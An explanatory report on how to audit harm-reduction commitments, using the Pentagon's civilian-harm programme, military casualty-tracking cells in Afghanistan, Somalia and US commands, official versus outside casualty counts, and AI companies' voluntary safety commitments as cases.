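# Auditing whether militaries and AI companies carry out their harm-reduction commitments

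## What it means to audit a harm-reduction commitment

A harm-reduction commitment is an organisation's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something to reduce harm. In 2022, for example, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also titled the Department of War since September 2025) published an action plan for reducing the harm its operations do to civilians. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, secure them and report publicly on them.

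Auditing a commitment means gathering evidence on whether the organisation has carried it out and reaching a conclusion that others can rely on. Auditors of company accounts work from accounting rules that already define what counts as a sale or a debt. Few harm-reduction commitments come with such rules, so an auditor usually has to start by working out what would count as keeping the commitment.

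### From statement to outcome

Several steps lie between a promise and any reduction in harm, and people who evaluate government programmes have long drawn such steps as a chain. *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government departments for Congress, calls this diagram a "logic model". It runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes.

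A chain of four links is enough to describe a harm-reduction commitment. The first is the statement itself. The second is resources, meaning staff, money and the authority to act. The third is the activities people carry out with those resources, such as training, tests and assessments of past incidents. The fourth is the outcome, meaning the change in harm that the commitment is supposed to bring about, such as fewer civilians killed. Resources and activities together make up the implementation, which is what the organisation does as distinct from what it wrote.

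A commitment can fail at any of these links. The statement may be too vague to break. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a promise to protect children, which one company might read as a duty to stop its model producing images of abuse and another as a duty to monitor how young children use a chatbot.

A commitment can lose its resources while its text stays the same, and someone reading only the published plan would miss the change. The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise its commands, with a staff of 40 at the start of 2025. The Intercept (2026) reported that the center then shrank to seven civilians and two members of the military. Yet the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, noted that as of April 2026 the department's secretary had still announced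 no decision on proposals to change the programme (DoD OIG, 2026).

At the activity link, staff may be in place but do something other than what the organisation promised. One item in the Pentagon's plan required the department's policy office to consider civilian harm in its planning guidance. When the inspector general's evaluators asked what it had done, the office pointed to its reviews of guidance and to updated military manuals, although other items in the plan already covered the manuals.

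Finally, an organisation can do everything it promised and see no change in harm, perhaps because the training was poor or the war got worse. Civilian deaths can also fall for reasons unrelated to the commitment, such as an end to the fighting. GAO's glossary reserves the term "impact evaluation" for work that estimates what would have happened without the programme. Such work first needs a measure of effect. According to DoD OIG, GAO recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon adopt measures of its plan's effect, but the Pentagon did not agree.

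The UN human rights office (OHCHR) met the same difficulty with treaties, which governments may sign and then neglect. An indicator here is an observable fact together with a rule for deciding whether it holds. OHCHR's *Report on Indicators for Monitoring Compliance with International Human Rights Instruments* (2006) sorts indicators into three kinds, running from intent to result. Structural indicators record whether the right laws and institutions exist, process indicators record effort, and outcome indicators record what people actually enjoy or suffer. OHCHR warns that good results on one kind may not lead to good results on the next. Outcome indicators also change slowly because each reflects many influences. Life expectancy, for example, depends on vaccination, schooling and food. An auditor can easily establish facts about intent, but they prove little about harm. Outcomes matter most,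 but they are also the hardest to attribute to the commitment.

### What makes an indicator usable

An auditor can use an indicator that has a named responsible party, a deadline, a yes-or-no rule for deciding whether it was met, and evidence that someone else can check. Leaving out any one of these causes a different problem.

Unless a commitment names a responsible party, nobody has to answer for a failure. The Pentagon's plan assigned many tasks jointly to all of its combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or in a field such as cyber). DoD OIG found that the plan's steering committee did not list responsible offices until December 2024, and that some entries still read "combatant commands". A commitment also needs a deadline, because otherwise the organization can always say it has not finished yet. OHCHR recommends adding a target value, which turns an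 indicator into a benchmark, such as vaccinating 90 per cent of one-year-olds within a set period rather than only recording the vaccination rate.

It is hard to write a yes-or-no rule that two people will apply the same way. Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies. Their first answers matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would match about half the time, so the scores still depended a good deal on the scorer's judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

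Even a precise indicator can measure something other than its name suggests. *Four People Performance Measures* (2009), a review by GAO's inspector general, lists nine attributes of a good measure, including clarity, which requires the measure's name to match its method. GAO's "leadership" measure failed on clarity because it recorded what employees thought of their immediate supervisors but not what they thought of the agency's strategic leadership.

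Take a promise as vague as "we will empower safety teams". The White House text has almost exactly this, with companies agreeing to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues turned it into a test with two parts. The company must identify such a team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. That is a real improvement on the original. It mostly concerns the resources link, however, and a team with staff and authority may still do very little. Covering the rest of the chain takes at least three indicators, for instance these (the figures are invented):

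| Link | Indicator | Rule for "yes" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | By 30 June, the chief executive gives the head of safety 50 full-time staff and written power to delay a release | Both facts hold on 30 June and again a year later | Payroll records; the signed grant of authority |
| Activity | Before every release this year, the head of safety completes a published list of tests and signs a decision | Every release has full test results and a signed decision that predates it | Test logs; signed decisions; release dates |
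| Outcome | By the end of next year, the head of safety cuts serious incidents per million users by a fifth | The rate is at most 80% of this year's, under the same definition of "serious" | The company's incident log, set against users' complaints and press reports |

Each of these measures can be gamed or misread. A company can reach 50 staff by renaming another department. The head of safety can approve every release without scrutiny, so an auditor would also want to know how often a decision delayed or changed a release. Even then, a record with no delays could mean that the products were safe or that the team had no power. The recorded incident rate may rise while harm falls, because a better-staffed team finds more incidents. The three measures together are much harder to satisfy by accident or pretence than any one alone.

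### Who audits, and what they can see

An organisation that reviews its own progress knows the most about it, but also has the strongest interest in what the review finds. Its account is a self-report until someone else checks it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It describes how launch dates pressure internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Self-reports are still useful because they supply the names, dates and documents that anyone else must start from.

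Official watchdogs, such as inspectors general, have legal powers to examine a department's work. For the Pentagon's plan, DoD OIG requested documents from every part of the department with a role in it, visited two sites and met nine outside organisations. But policy officials refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or open the tool in which offices recorded their own progress. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's top officers, later objected that it had verified what the commands entered, but the evaluators could not confirm this without access to the tool. Inspectors general also cannot compel a department to act on their recommendations. They may also lack independence, because the government they examine can remove them. Just Security pointed out that the Pentagon's inspector general was suddenly dismissed during the evaluation and that the successor's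 past ties to the Trump administration had raised concerns, but the office still published a critical report.

Most people outside an organisation have only its public documents. Wang and colleagues deliberately used only what the companies had released by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Anyone can repeat such an audit, which is a considerable strength. But, as the researchers acknowledge, companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. Brundage and colleagues add that public material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

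Some outsiders get inside access, and here the amount of access matters a great deal. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

- Limited assurance: the auditor typically spends a few weeks on a single system, queries several versions of it and sees a small amount of internal information.
- Moderate assurance: over some months, the auditor reads internal safety documents, interviews staff and reruns a sample of the company's own tests.
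- High assurance: the work lasts years, with full access to the inner workings of the models and the freedom to look into anything.
- Very high assurance: the auditor can detect a company that is actively trying to deceive.

In January 2026 they judged that limited assurance was achievable immediately and moderate assurance within months with some investment, but that the two higher levels were not yet feasible. The company usually grants this kind of access under a private contract, has a large say over timing, scope and publication, and sometimes helps to fund the assessor.

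### Two ways of getting the answer wrong

An audit can credit an organization with work it hasn't done, or miss work it did but didn't disclose. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of US public companies, describes similar errors in financial auditing. "Incorrect acceptance" means concluding from a sample that misstated accounts are sound, and "incorrect rejection" means concluding that sound accounts are misstated. The board regards incorrect rejection mainly as a waste of effort, since an auditor who wrongly suspects a problem will ordinarily run more checks and discover the truth. But an outsider who has only public documents may have no more checks to run, so the error can go uncorrected indefinitely.

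The scores given by Wang and colleagues could understate or overstate what a company had done. A company that did the work without disclosing it received a zero, the same as a company that did nothing. This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a full description of the defences could help a thief. Companies that made no image or audio models received the full score for watermarking (marking AI-made media so that people can recognise it) because they had nothing to mark.

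Official rating scales can also be misleading. When DoD OIG rated individual offices, it used "at risk" both for work that was going badly and for cases where evidence was missing. It rated a task "mostly complete" once more than half of the responsible offices had finished or were on track, so a task could get that label before any office had finished.

The obvious fix is to allow a third answer, "cannot tell", but excluding those answers can change the score. In the GAO staff survey behind the "leadership" measure, the agency left out everyone who answered that they had no basis to judge, and GAO OIG found that this changed two of the agency's scores by 6 and 13 percentage points. An auditor who allows a third answer should publish how often it was given, next to the score.

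Auditors can also miss problems by looking in the wrong place. The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones; to find unrecorded sales, they might start from shipping documents. Similarly, an auditor cannot find unrecorded civilian deaths in a military's own log and has to turn to hospitals, witnesses or local news. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues describe audits that correctly find a flagship product well-behaved but reach the wrong conclusion about the company, which may be running a riskier version internally.

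### Why compare militaries with AI companies

Militaries and AI companies pose similar problems for an auditor. Both largely judge themselves. Both also keep information secret, sometimes with good reason. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of AI security should stay confidential, and the same is true of much of what a military knows about its targets. Finally, both can argue that too much caution would give their rivals an advantage.

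The comparison between militaries and AI companies is weakest at the outcome link. People can count civilian deaths, even if the counts disagree. Many of the harms that AI companies promise to prevent, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with a model's help, have not occurred. A year without such a disaster doesn't show that a company was careful, because a careless company could have been lucky. For these harms, an auditor has to rely on resources and activity, with no outcome to check them against. The comparison is stronger for fraud and for chatbot conversations that encourage self-harm, which already have victims.

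## Civilian-harm tracking cells in Afghanistan, Somalia and later US commands

People can judge a military's promises by civilian deaths only if someone records those deaths. In a few wars, a small military staff called a tracking cell has done this. It logs and assesses reports of civilian harm and passes the lessons to commanders. Much of what outsiders later learn about outcomes comes from the cell, although its staff work for the force whose conduct they record.

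### How the first cells came about

On 22 August 2008 a coalition gunship fired on the Afghan village of Azizabad. Officials first said the attack had killed 30 militants and no civilians, then admitted five civilian deaths a few hours later. The Afghan interior ministry counted 76 and the UN mission about 90, 60 of them children. General David McKiernan, who commanded the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), dismissed the higher figures until phone footage of the bodies appeared. A new investigation then counted 33 civilian deaths. Officers also discovered that units had no obvious person to send reports of civilian casualties to, so headquarters had been briefing journalists from outdated accounts.

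McKiernan responded by creating the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, which began as two people with a spreadsheet in Kabul. According to *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025), he believed that outside reports of civilian deaths were enemy propaganda and initially wanted the cell to gather facts to rebut them. The cell found that many of the reports were true.

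ISAF expanded the cell in 2011 because it had proved useful, not in response to a scandal. According to documents that Lecolle, Sathyanarayanan and Volle-Marvaldi collected for a teaching case, the cell had enough data by late 2009 to look for trends, and ISAF then expanded it into the Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team. The new team had a colonel in charge, more staff and closer contact with civil society. It studied particular weapons and types of operation and reported its findings to a board under ISAF's deputy commander.

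The African Union's force in Somalia, which was fighting the armed group al-Shabaab, took longer to build a cell. Its artillery fire in populated areas had caused growing concern. According to *Civilian harm reporting mechanisms* (Bijl, 2022), a UN Security Council resolution mandated the cell in 2012, but the cell did not start work until June 2015. The plan was older than the mandate, since Grubeck (2011) listed the cell by name in a report researched the year before the resolution. An auditor who relied on the resolution would have credited the force with a working cell three years too early.

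The Somali cell was meant to track more kinds of harm than the Afghan one: deaths, injuries, sexual exploitation and abuse, and damage to property, including livestock. But Rupesinghe (2019) found that the force's division into sectors hindered information sharing, that the mission and the African Union had given the cell too little priority, and that there was no fund to pay victims. Training for Peace's *Workshop to develop Standard Operating Procedure for Ex Gratia payment* (2016) records that experts met in October 2016 to draft a payment procedure, but more than two years later the cell still had no money to carry it out.

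### Following one strike through the steps

ISAF's rules describe most fully how a cell works. A strike in a later war, on the Iraqi town of Hawija, better shows where information gets lost, because a Dutch commission of inquiry reconstructed what officials had known. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s flying for the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a car-bomb factory there. The explosives inside caused a second, far larger blast. Planners had assumed the industrial area would be empty at midnight, but factory owners lived on site and displaced people were sheltering nearby. The commission found that at least 70 civilians died. The account below of the aftermath comes from Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues.

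A cell's work starts with a report, which may come from the troops involved, relatives, officials, journalists or the UN. Under ISAF's later rules, a unit that knew or suspected it had harmed civilians had to send a first report at the end of the engagement and a fuller account within another four hours. Much harm is missed at this stage. Pilots rarely see who is inside a building. Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan* reports that harm by special operations forces and clandestine agencies was particularly hard to account for. Victims may not know that a reporting channel exists, or may be unable to use it. Bijl found that African Union and US operations relied on online forms in Somalia and Yemen, where many civilians have little or no internet access. After Hawija, the Dutch after-action report left out suspicions of civilian harm, so the normal Dutch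 investigation procedure did not start.

Staff then log the report. The register in Kabul held the time and place of each operation, the unit, the type of operation and any known deaths. Because it covered operations as well as complaints, staff could question a unit that had fired its weapons but reported no civilian casualties. They still needed outside sources for anything a unit left out.

The Kabul cell then matched each allegation against the coordinates where aircraft had dropped bombs, so it could usually tell which unit had been near the alleged incident. It could dismiss an allegation that matched no strike, which is reasonable only if the strike record is complete. Britain's one admitted civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State shows the risk of relying on an incomplete record. A US-led team checked the report of that death and found no coalition strike in the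 area.

Military reviews of aerial video can also miss civilian casualties. They did in 19 of 21 cases from Afghanistan in 2010 where investigators on the ground found them. Rubble hides bodies, and people die of their wounds after the aircraft has left. In the Hawija case, the Dutch defence ministry told the commission that footage from the day after the strike had been overwritten. Journalists later found that it still existed.

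The cell then decides whether the harm happened. In US commands, it now confirms a report if it is "more likely than not" that the command's operation harmed civilians. This rule can distort totals. If a cell receives ten reports that each have a 40% chance of being true, it confirms none, although on average four are true. If each has a 60% chance, it confirms all ten, although on average only six are true. Where forces have no access to the ground, more reports are likely to fall below this threshold for lack of evidence.

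ISAF tried to get better evidence by forming assessment teams of operations experts, lawyers and medical staff within 24 hours. They could interview the troops and examine the scene, but they did not always speak to local witnesses. The teams sometimes cleared the coalition. One arrived during the fighting and found that a village elder the coalition had supposedly killed was alive. Casualty figures also depend on who counts as a civilian. A 2010 coalition briefing counted only women and children as civilian casualties, which excluded all adult men. In the Hawija case, the US Army investigated the reports of civilian deaths and found them credible.

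A finding is of little use until it reaches someone who can act on it. The US Army shared its conclusion with the Dutch ministry, which did not immediately pass it to the public prosecutors who had to decide on further steps. The ministry did not tell parliament either, and the public did not learn that the Netherlands was responsible until journalists reported it in 2019.

NATO's non-binding guidelines for Afghanistan asked forces to make amends by acknowledging harm promptly and offering money or help in kind, without regard to legal liability. Forces were to work through village elders where possible. The Dutch government set aside €4.5 million in 2021 for reconstruction in Hawija, six years after the strike there. The Dutch peace organisation PAX estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of those who benefited were people the strike had harmed.

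The last steps are to look for patterns across many incidents and to change tactics. ISAF's records showed that its convoys had killed or injured 199 civilians between 2008 and 2010, and that troops had killed or injured another 388 when they fired on people or vehicles they took for a threat, often at checkpoints. Commanders issued rules on safe driving, put up barriers to slow approaching cars and told soldiers at what angle to fire warning shots. US analysts also found that over half of all incidents began when troops mistook civilians for fighters. Earlier precautions had concentrated on bystanders near a known target, so they did little to prevent these mistakes. A military can easily skip these steps without outsiders noticing, because it can still confirm individual cases and publish totals.

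### Did the cells reduce harm?

The UN's yearly counts are the best starting point because the coalition did not produce them. They cover deaths the UN attributed to all "pro-government forces", meaning the Afghan army and police as well as international troops.

| Year | Deaths attributed to pro-government forces | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | ISAF sets up the tracking cell |
| 2009 | 596 | ISAF restricts air strikes on homes in July; the cell has enough data for trend analysis by the end of the year |
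| 2012 | 316 | ISAF limits aerial bombing in June; the Afghan government leads over 80% of operations by September |

Deaths fell by 28% in the first year and by 62% over the four years. A passage in the documents from Lecolle and colleagues presents these numbers as proof that tracking and analysis worked. That is hard to accept for 2009, because the cell could not analyse trends properly until late that year, by which time most of the year's fall must already have happened. A more likely cause is the July 2009 order by General Stanley McChrystal, McKiernan's successor, that allowed air strikes on residential compounds only under very limited conditions. Some fall was also to be expected because the baseline was unusually high. Civilian deaths caused by all sides had risen by almost 40% in 2008, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Civilian casualties in Afghanistan*.

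However, the early improvement came as the war intensified. The UN's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* counted 5,978 civilians killed or injured by all parties, the most since 2001, and ISAF's troop numbers were rising. ISAF's forces had probably changed how they fought, and the UN credited the improvement to measures taken by the international military.

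The later fall has more competing explanations. The US announced a withdrawal schedule in June 2011, a year before the new limits on bombing, according to a timeline in Science (2014). Handing operations to Afghan forces would not in itself have removed any deaths from the UN's figures, which covered Afghan forces too, but it probably meant fewer operations by foreign troops with heavy air support.

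Larry Lewis, who led several of the US military's own studies of civilian casualties and wrote the US chapter in the volume by Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues, gives the cells and the analysis built on them more credit. He reports that civilian casualties fell by 20% in the first year after ISAF changed its training and procedures to address the causes that analysts had found. The studies found no apparent harm to the mission and no rise in casualties among friendly forces. He also describes an earlier case in Iraq, where in 2005 the US-led headquarters made units report every civilian harmed at checkpoints and by convoys, then sent troops lists of common risk factors. By 2006, the number of civilians harmed in these incidents had fallen. The two cases support each other, but neither had a comparison group, and Lewis was assessing work he had taken part in.

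Researchers also studied how civilian deaths affected the coalition itself. Radha Iyengar, an economist working with ISAF, found that attacks on coalition troops rose after the coalition harmed civilians and stayed higher for fourteen weeks. Researchers later estimated that avoiding one incident with at least two civilian casualties meant six fewer insurgent attacks over the next six weeks. The link need not be revenge, since heavy fighting could cause both the casualties and the attacks. But violence rose less after insurgents harmed civilians, which suggests that heavy fighting was not the whole explanation. These findings are not direct evidence of whether a cell saves lives, but they help explain why commanders listened to one, since McChrystal's staff used the findings to persuade soldiers who thought the new restrictions put them in danger.

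The most useful evidence may come from two missions that had tracking cells but whose commanders, Lewis writes, made no operational changes in response to rising civilian harm. The coalition against Islamic State modelled its cell on the earlier ones in Afghanistan, and the NATO mission that replaced ISAF in 2015 also kept one. The coalition had no mechanism for finding trends in its data, and in Afghanistan the link between the cell and the command had been cut. By 2018 the Kabul team had shrunk and had a backlog of reports, in a year when air operations killed at least 536 civilians. Both cases show that a cell can keep processing reports while harm rises, although the wars were different and the battles for Mosul and Raqqa would have been deadly under any system.

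Tracking probably helped ISAF reduce some kinds of harm, especially on the roads and at checkpoints, because commanders wanted the information and gave orders based on it. The orders on air strikes may well have saved more lives than tracking did, but nobody has separated the two effects. The evidence for Somalia doesn't support even a tentative conclusion. According to UNSOM, the UN's mission there, the UN attributed 4% of the 4,585 civilian casualties it documented between January 2016 and mid-October 2017 to the African Union force, or roughly 180 people. Without a comparable count from before June 2015, it is impossible to tell from this figure whether the cell made a difference.

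### Assessment cells in US commands

By 2019 both US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and the coalition against Islamic State had civilian casualty teams. The monitoring group Airwars had dealt with these teams for years, as its *Interim Better Practice Recommendations for DoD* (2019) describes. US Africa Command began publishing quarterly reports on civilian casualties in 2020. Practice still varied by command and war. Lessons about checkpoints in Iraq had not reached forces in Afghanistan, and many lessons from Afghanistan did not reach the forces fighting Islamic State.

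The Pentagon's Instruction 3000.17, in force since December 2023, was meant to end that cycle by making the work permanent. It provides for civilian harm assessment cells in the commands that run operations. A cell collects reports from inside and outside the military, gathers records and decides whether it is more likely than not that a US operation harmed civilians. This assessment is separate from a formal investigation, which can examine causes and possible misconduct in more depth. The separation matters because a lawful strike can still kill civilians, and a command that looked only for violations would learn nothing from such a strike. The findings should inform the response to victims and future operations, the two steps that earlier cells most often missed.

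The cells need staff to do this. In 2025 the Pentagon ended funding for most of the positions it had created under its 2022 civilian-harm action plan, and the people in them moved to other duties or left. The inspector general's audit of that plan also examined the cells. Lewis sees some continuing demand for the work because, during the 2025 US air campaign in Yemen, the head of Central Command regularly stressed how much his civilian-harm team helped. Yet Airwars counted almost as many civilians killed by US action in Yemen in 52 days of that campaign as in the previous 23 years. A commander's praise is therefore weak evidence that a team is limiting harm, although nobody knows what the toll would have been without the team.

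### Dutch and British practice

The Netherlands changed its approach after its role in the Hawija strike became public. Its defence ministry has opened an online portal for reports of civilian harm, has met regularly since 2021 with a group of academics and civil society organisations, and is exploring special training for staff who select targets. The commission wanted more Dutch analysts inside coalition targeting, because in 2015 the Dutch had relied on US intelligence that they could not verify. In March 2025 the defence minister apologised to the mayor of Hawija but maintained that the strike was lawful. Jessica Dorsey, who wrote the Dutch chapter for Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues, advises the ministry as part of the civil society group and presents the reforms as a model for Britain. Her account shows how much the reforms depended on outside pressure, since the ministry disclosed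 its role after press reports and the missing video turned up only after the commission had finished.

Britain had some of the same tools but let them lapse. During the Afghan war a British officer developed a method for tracking civilian harm, and the British Army Review article *Civilian Battle Damage Assessment Ratios* proposed adding it to the army's existing reviews of its operations. But in 2011 the defence ministry said it did not collate figures on civilian casualties, citing the difficulty and risks of collecting reliable data. It paid £31.8 million for some of the harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, across 6,633 cases. By 2016 the authority to make such voluntary payments in those countries had ended, and nothing replaced it for the air campaign against Islamic State.

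In that campaign Britain reported more than 1,700 air strikes, 4,315 enemy fighters killed or injured, and one civilian casualty. The coalition it fought in has judged it credible that a British strike in Mosul in 2016 harmed civilians, but Britain denies this. When Airwars took the government to a tribunal in 2023 over its refusal to explain how it tracks casualties, a senior official responsible for operational policy did not know what standard of proof the ministry applied. The official total of one is therefore weak evidence of how many civilians died, because it could result from careful strikes or from a system that almost never registers a death.

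The ministry's own study, completed in November 2025, has since reached much the same conclusions. According to *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response* (Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, 2026), the study found that Britain has no central register of incidents or allegations, no formal approach to tracking and no formal procedure for investigating civilian harm. It also found that preventing such harm is deeply embedded in British military culture, but this claim is difficult to test without a register. The study recommended developing a tracking system, formalising investigations and reviving the old arrangements for amends. The ministry has released only a summary and does not intend to publish the full study.

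## The Pentagon's civilian casualty counts checked against outside counts

The public learns what US commands conclude about civilian deaths mainly from a yearly Pentagon report to Congress, which section 1057 of the defence act for 2018 requires. According to Just Security's *Congress Steps Up Accountability for Drones Strikes and Other Military Operations*, lawmakers passed the act on the day the New York Times Magazine published its reporters' findings, which showed far more deaths than the military had acknowledged. The Pentagon writes the yearly report itself, but the law sets out what it must contain, so outsiders can check it against the law as well as against other counts.

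### What the law requires

The Pentagon must send Congress an annual report listing the previous year's operations that it has confirmed, or reasonably suspects, harmed civilians. The report must also give the number of combatant casualties and describe how the Pentagon assesses reports of harm. It is due by 1 May, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019). Congress later amended the law, according to the department's *Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2019). The public version must now cover every required point and come out when Congress receives the report, unless the secretary of defense certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security.

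The first report, on operations in 2017, fell short of these duties. In *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps*, Human Rights First objected that the report gave only lump totals, with no combatant casualties or list of suspected operations, and that 450 reports of civilian casualties were still outstanding.

The latest report, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), is better because it gives the date, place and type of every operation that the department accepts harmed civilians. But it still has no figures for combatants, and it gives only the number of suspected incidents in Yemen (15), without dates or places. Congress did not receive the report until August 2026. In *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2026), Reed, the senior Democrat on the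 Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the department had delayed it for months.

### How a command accepts or rejects a report

As the department describes it, the "more likely than not" rule for accepting reports sounds generous. The command should accept a report if there is reason to believe that a US operation harmed civilians and no greater reason to believe that it did not. A single believable account would be enough if there were no evidence against it.

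A report can fail before anyone weighs it in this way. Staff first need a date, a time, a specific location and some sign that US forces were responsible, and they are supposed to go back to the source for anything missing. They can also recommend dropping a report that matches no recorded operation, as the earlier cell in Kabul could, so the result depends partly on how widely they search the records.

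The count also leaves out some deaths by definition. The department excludes anyone it judges to have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. It counts only harm from US-operated weapons, even when several countries planned the strike together. Deaths from the Dutch bombing of Hawija would therefore not appear in a US total, but an outside count of the coalition's victims would include them.

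In practice, commands have rejected most reports of civilian casualties. Airwars' *Military Reports*, a collection of official statements, includes the coalition's own tally for its war against Islamic State up to April 2017. The coalition had received 440 reports and found 118 (27%) credible. The share was lower in June 2018. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2018) announced that the coalition had finished assessing 125 reports that month, accepting 16, rejecting 106 and setting aside three as duplicates. Another 234 remained open.

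### What the official reviews found

In late 2017 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Joseph Dunford, ordered a review of civilian casualties from US air and artillery strikes in the Middle East and Africa between 2015 and 2017. A team from the National Defense University conducted it, relying heavily on interviews with military personnel. The team finished in April 2018, but the Pentagon did not release the review until February 2019, with many passages blacked out.

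Two analysts who had advised the team wrote in Just Security about a footnote in which the team declined to explain either the rise in civilian casualties or the difference between military and outside counts. Even so, the team found that the standards for checking outside allegations varied significantly and that some could be seen as restrictive. It recommended searching a wider area and a longer period for a matching strike, and proposed a "disputed" category between confirmed and rejected reports. SJAC's *US Military Report on Civilian Casualties Fails to Address Syrian Concerns* describes this category as a way to replace one number with a range, but eight years later the Pentagon still publishes a single total.

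The team disagreed about civilians whom troops had mistaken for fighters. Army Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes to how US investigates, reports civilian war* (2019) reported that the majority found the procedure for identifying targets had "sufficient guidance and structure" and did not increase the risk to civilians. Two members dissented in a footnote, which the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* summarises. They argued that troops usually do not know when they have misidentified someone, so interviewing them will not uncover the mistake. They expected the military to systematically undercount such deaths in the war against Islamic State, because few US forces were on the ground and the process for handling outside reports was sometimes too restrictive. The dissenters have the stronger argument, because the military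 records a civilian mistaken for a fighter as an enemy death, and only outside evidence is likely to change that record.

Congress then required an independent assessment, which the research organisation RAND published in 2022 as *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues wrote it with Larry Lewis, the analyst of the Afghan cells. They concluded that the department was not adequately organised, trained or equipped for its responsibilities. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes how poor the records were. Each command kept its data in its own spreadsheets. Officials reviewing one incident could not open the damage assessment because it was on a classified network they could not access. In another case, an official had to fly to another country to watch the video. One US officer knew from experience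 that data was missing but could not tell the researchers how much.

For Syria in 2019, the Pentagon reported 21 civilian casualties, while Airwars reported between 490 and 1,118. Michael McNerney called the official estimates "far too low" in an interview reported in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022). His team had found Airwars' procedures very rigorous and the military's flawed by comparison.

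RAND also studied the battle for Raqqa, the Syrian city that US and Kurdish-led forces took from Islamic State. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don’t do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), the researchers traced most of the harm to conditions on the ground and poor intelligence. They found that the coalition had followed its own policies, but that those policies did too little to prevent avoidable harm. They did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war.

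The gap between counts was especially wide for Raqqa. The World's *Pentagon’s civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* (2019) compared the Pentagon's count of 162 deaths with the more than 1,600 that Airwars and Amnesty International had documented. Amnesty's investigator, Donatella Rovera, said that groups like hers had documented most of the Pentagon's cases first, which would mean that even the official count relied heavily on outside work.

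### Working through the gap for 2017

The largest counts to compare are from 2017, because of the coalition's battles for Mosul and Raqqa. In its first yearly report, the Pentagon acknowledged fewer than 500 civilian deaths across all its wars. A year later it raised the figure for Iraq and Syria alone to 793, according to Mother Jones' *When It Comes to Counting Dead Civilians, the Pentagon Has Its Own* (2019). Airwars estimated that coalition strikes in those two countries had probably killed between 3,923 and 6,102 civilians in 766 separate events, an estimate reproduced in Common Dreams' *Carnage Concealed* (2018).

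Delay explains part of the gap. The revision closed between 9% and 20% of the gap to Airwars' lower figure, but the exact share is unknown because the first report did not say how many of its deaths were in Iraq and Syria. At least 3,130 deaths remained in dispute.

Most of the rest comes from events the coalition had not accepted. When Airwars made its estimate, the coalition had accepted 93 of the 766 events. By the time Airwars reviewed the following year, the coalition had accepted 157 events for 2017 but still not 674 others. Airwars graded these "fair", meaning that at least two credible sources reported the harm, nobody contested the reports, and the coalition had confirmed strikes in the area.

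Because of that last condition, the coalition could hardly dismiss these events by saying it had not been bombing nearby. It could still fail to match an event to a strike record if the logged time or coordinates were slightly off, which is why the Joint Staff team wanted a wider search.

Rejections on this scale can hide many deaths even if most of them are correct. The 16 reports that the coalition accepted in June 2018 involved 105 deaths, between six and seven each. Suppose that only a quarter of the 106 it rejected were true and that they were equally deadly. The coalition would then have missed about 170 deaths in one month's decisions. (The reports covered several years, so these would not all belong to 2017.)

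Many of the deaths were hard to see from the air. Chris Woods, the founder of Airwars, said most civilians in Raqqa died when buildings collapsed on them. Troops had gone to the scene to investigate in Afghanistan but were not doing so in Iraq and Syria, a difference the journalist Nick Schifrin raised with Lewis in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*.

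Definitions also explain some of the gap between the Pentagon's counts and outside counts, because they affect how misidentified civilians and deaths from allied weapons are counted. Nobody outside the military can say how much each cause contributes. A lack of site visits, an incomplete log and a narrow search can all lead to the same verdict, and the Joint Staff team noted that Central Command usually gave the public little explanation beyond "not credible". Publishing the reason for each rejection would make it possible to work out how much of the gap each cause explains, and would cost much less than visiting every site.

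### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties* recounts that the Pentagon initially concluded it had killed Islamic State militants preparing to bomb American troops. The Pentagon corrected its account only after outside reporting contradicted it.

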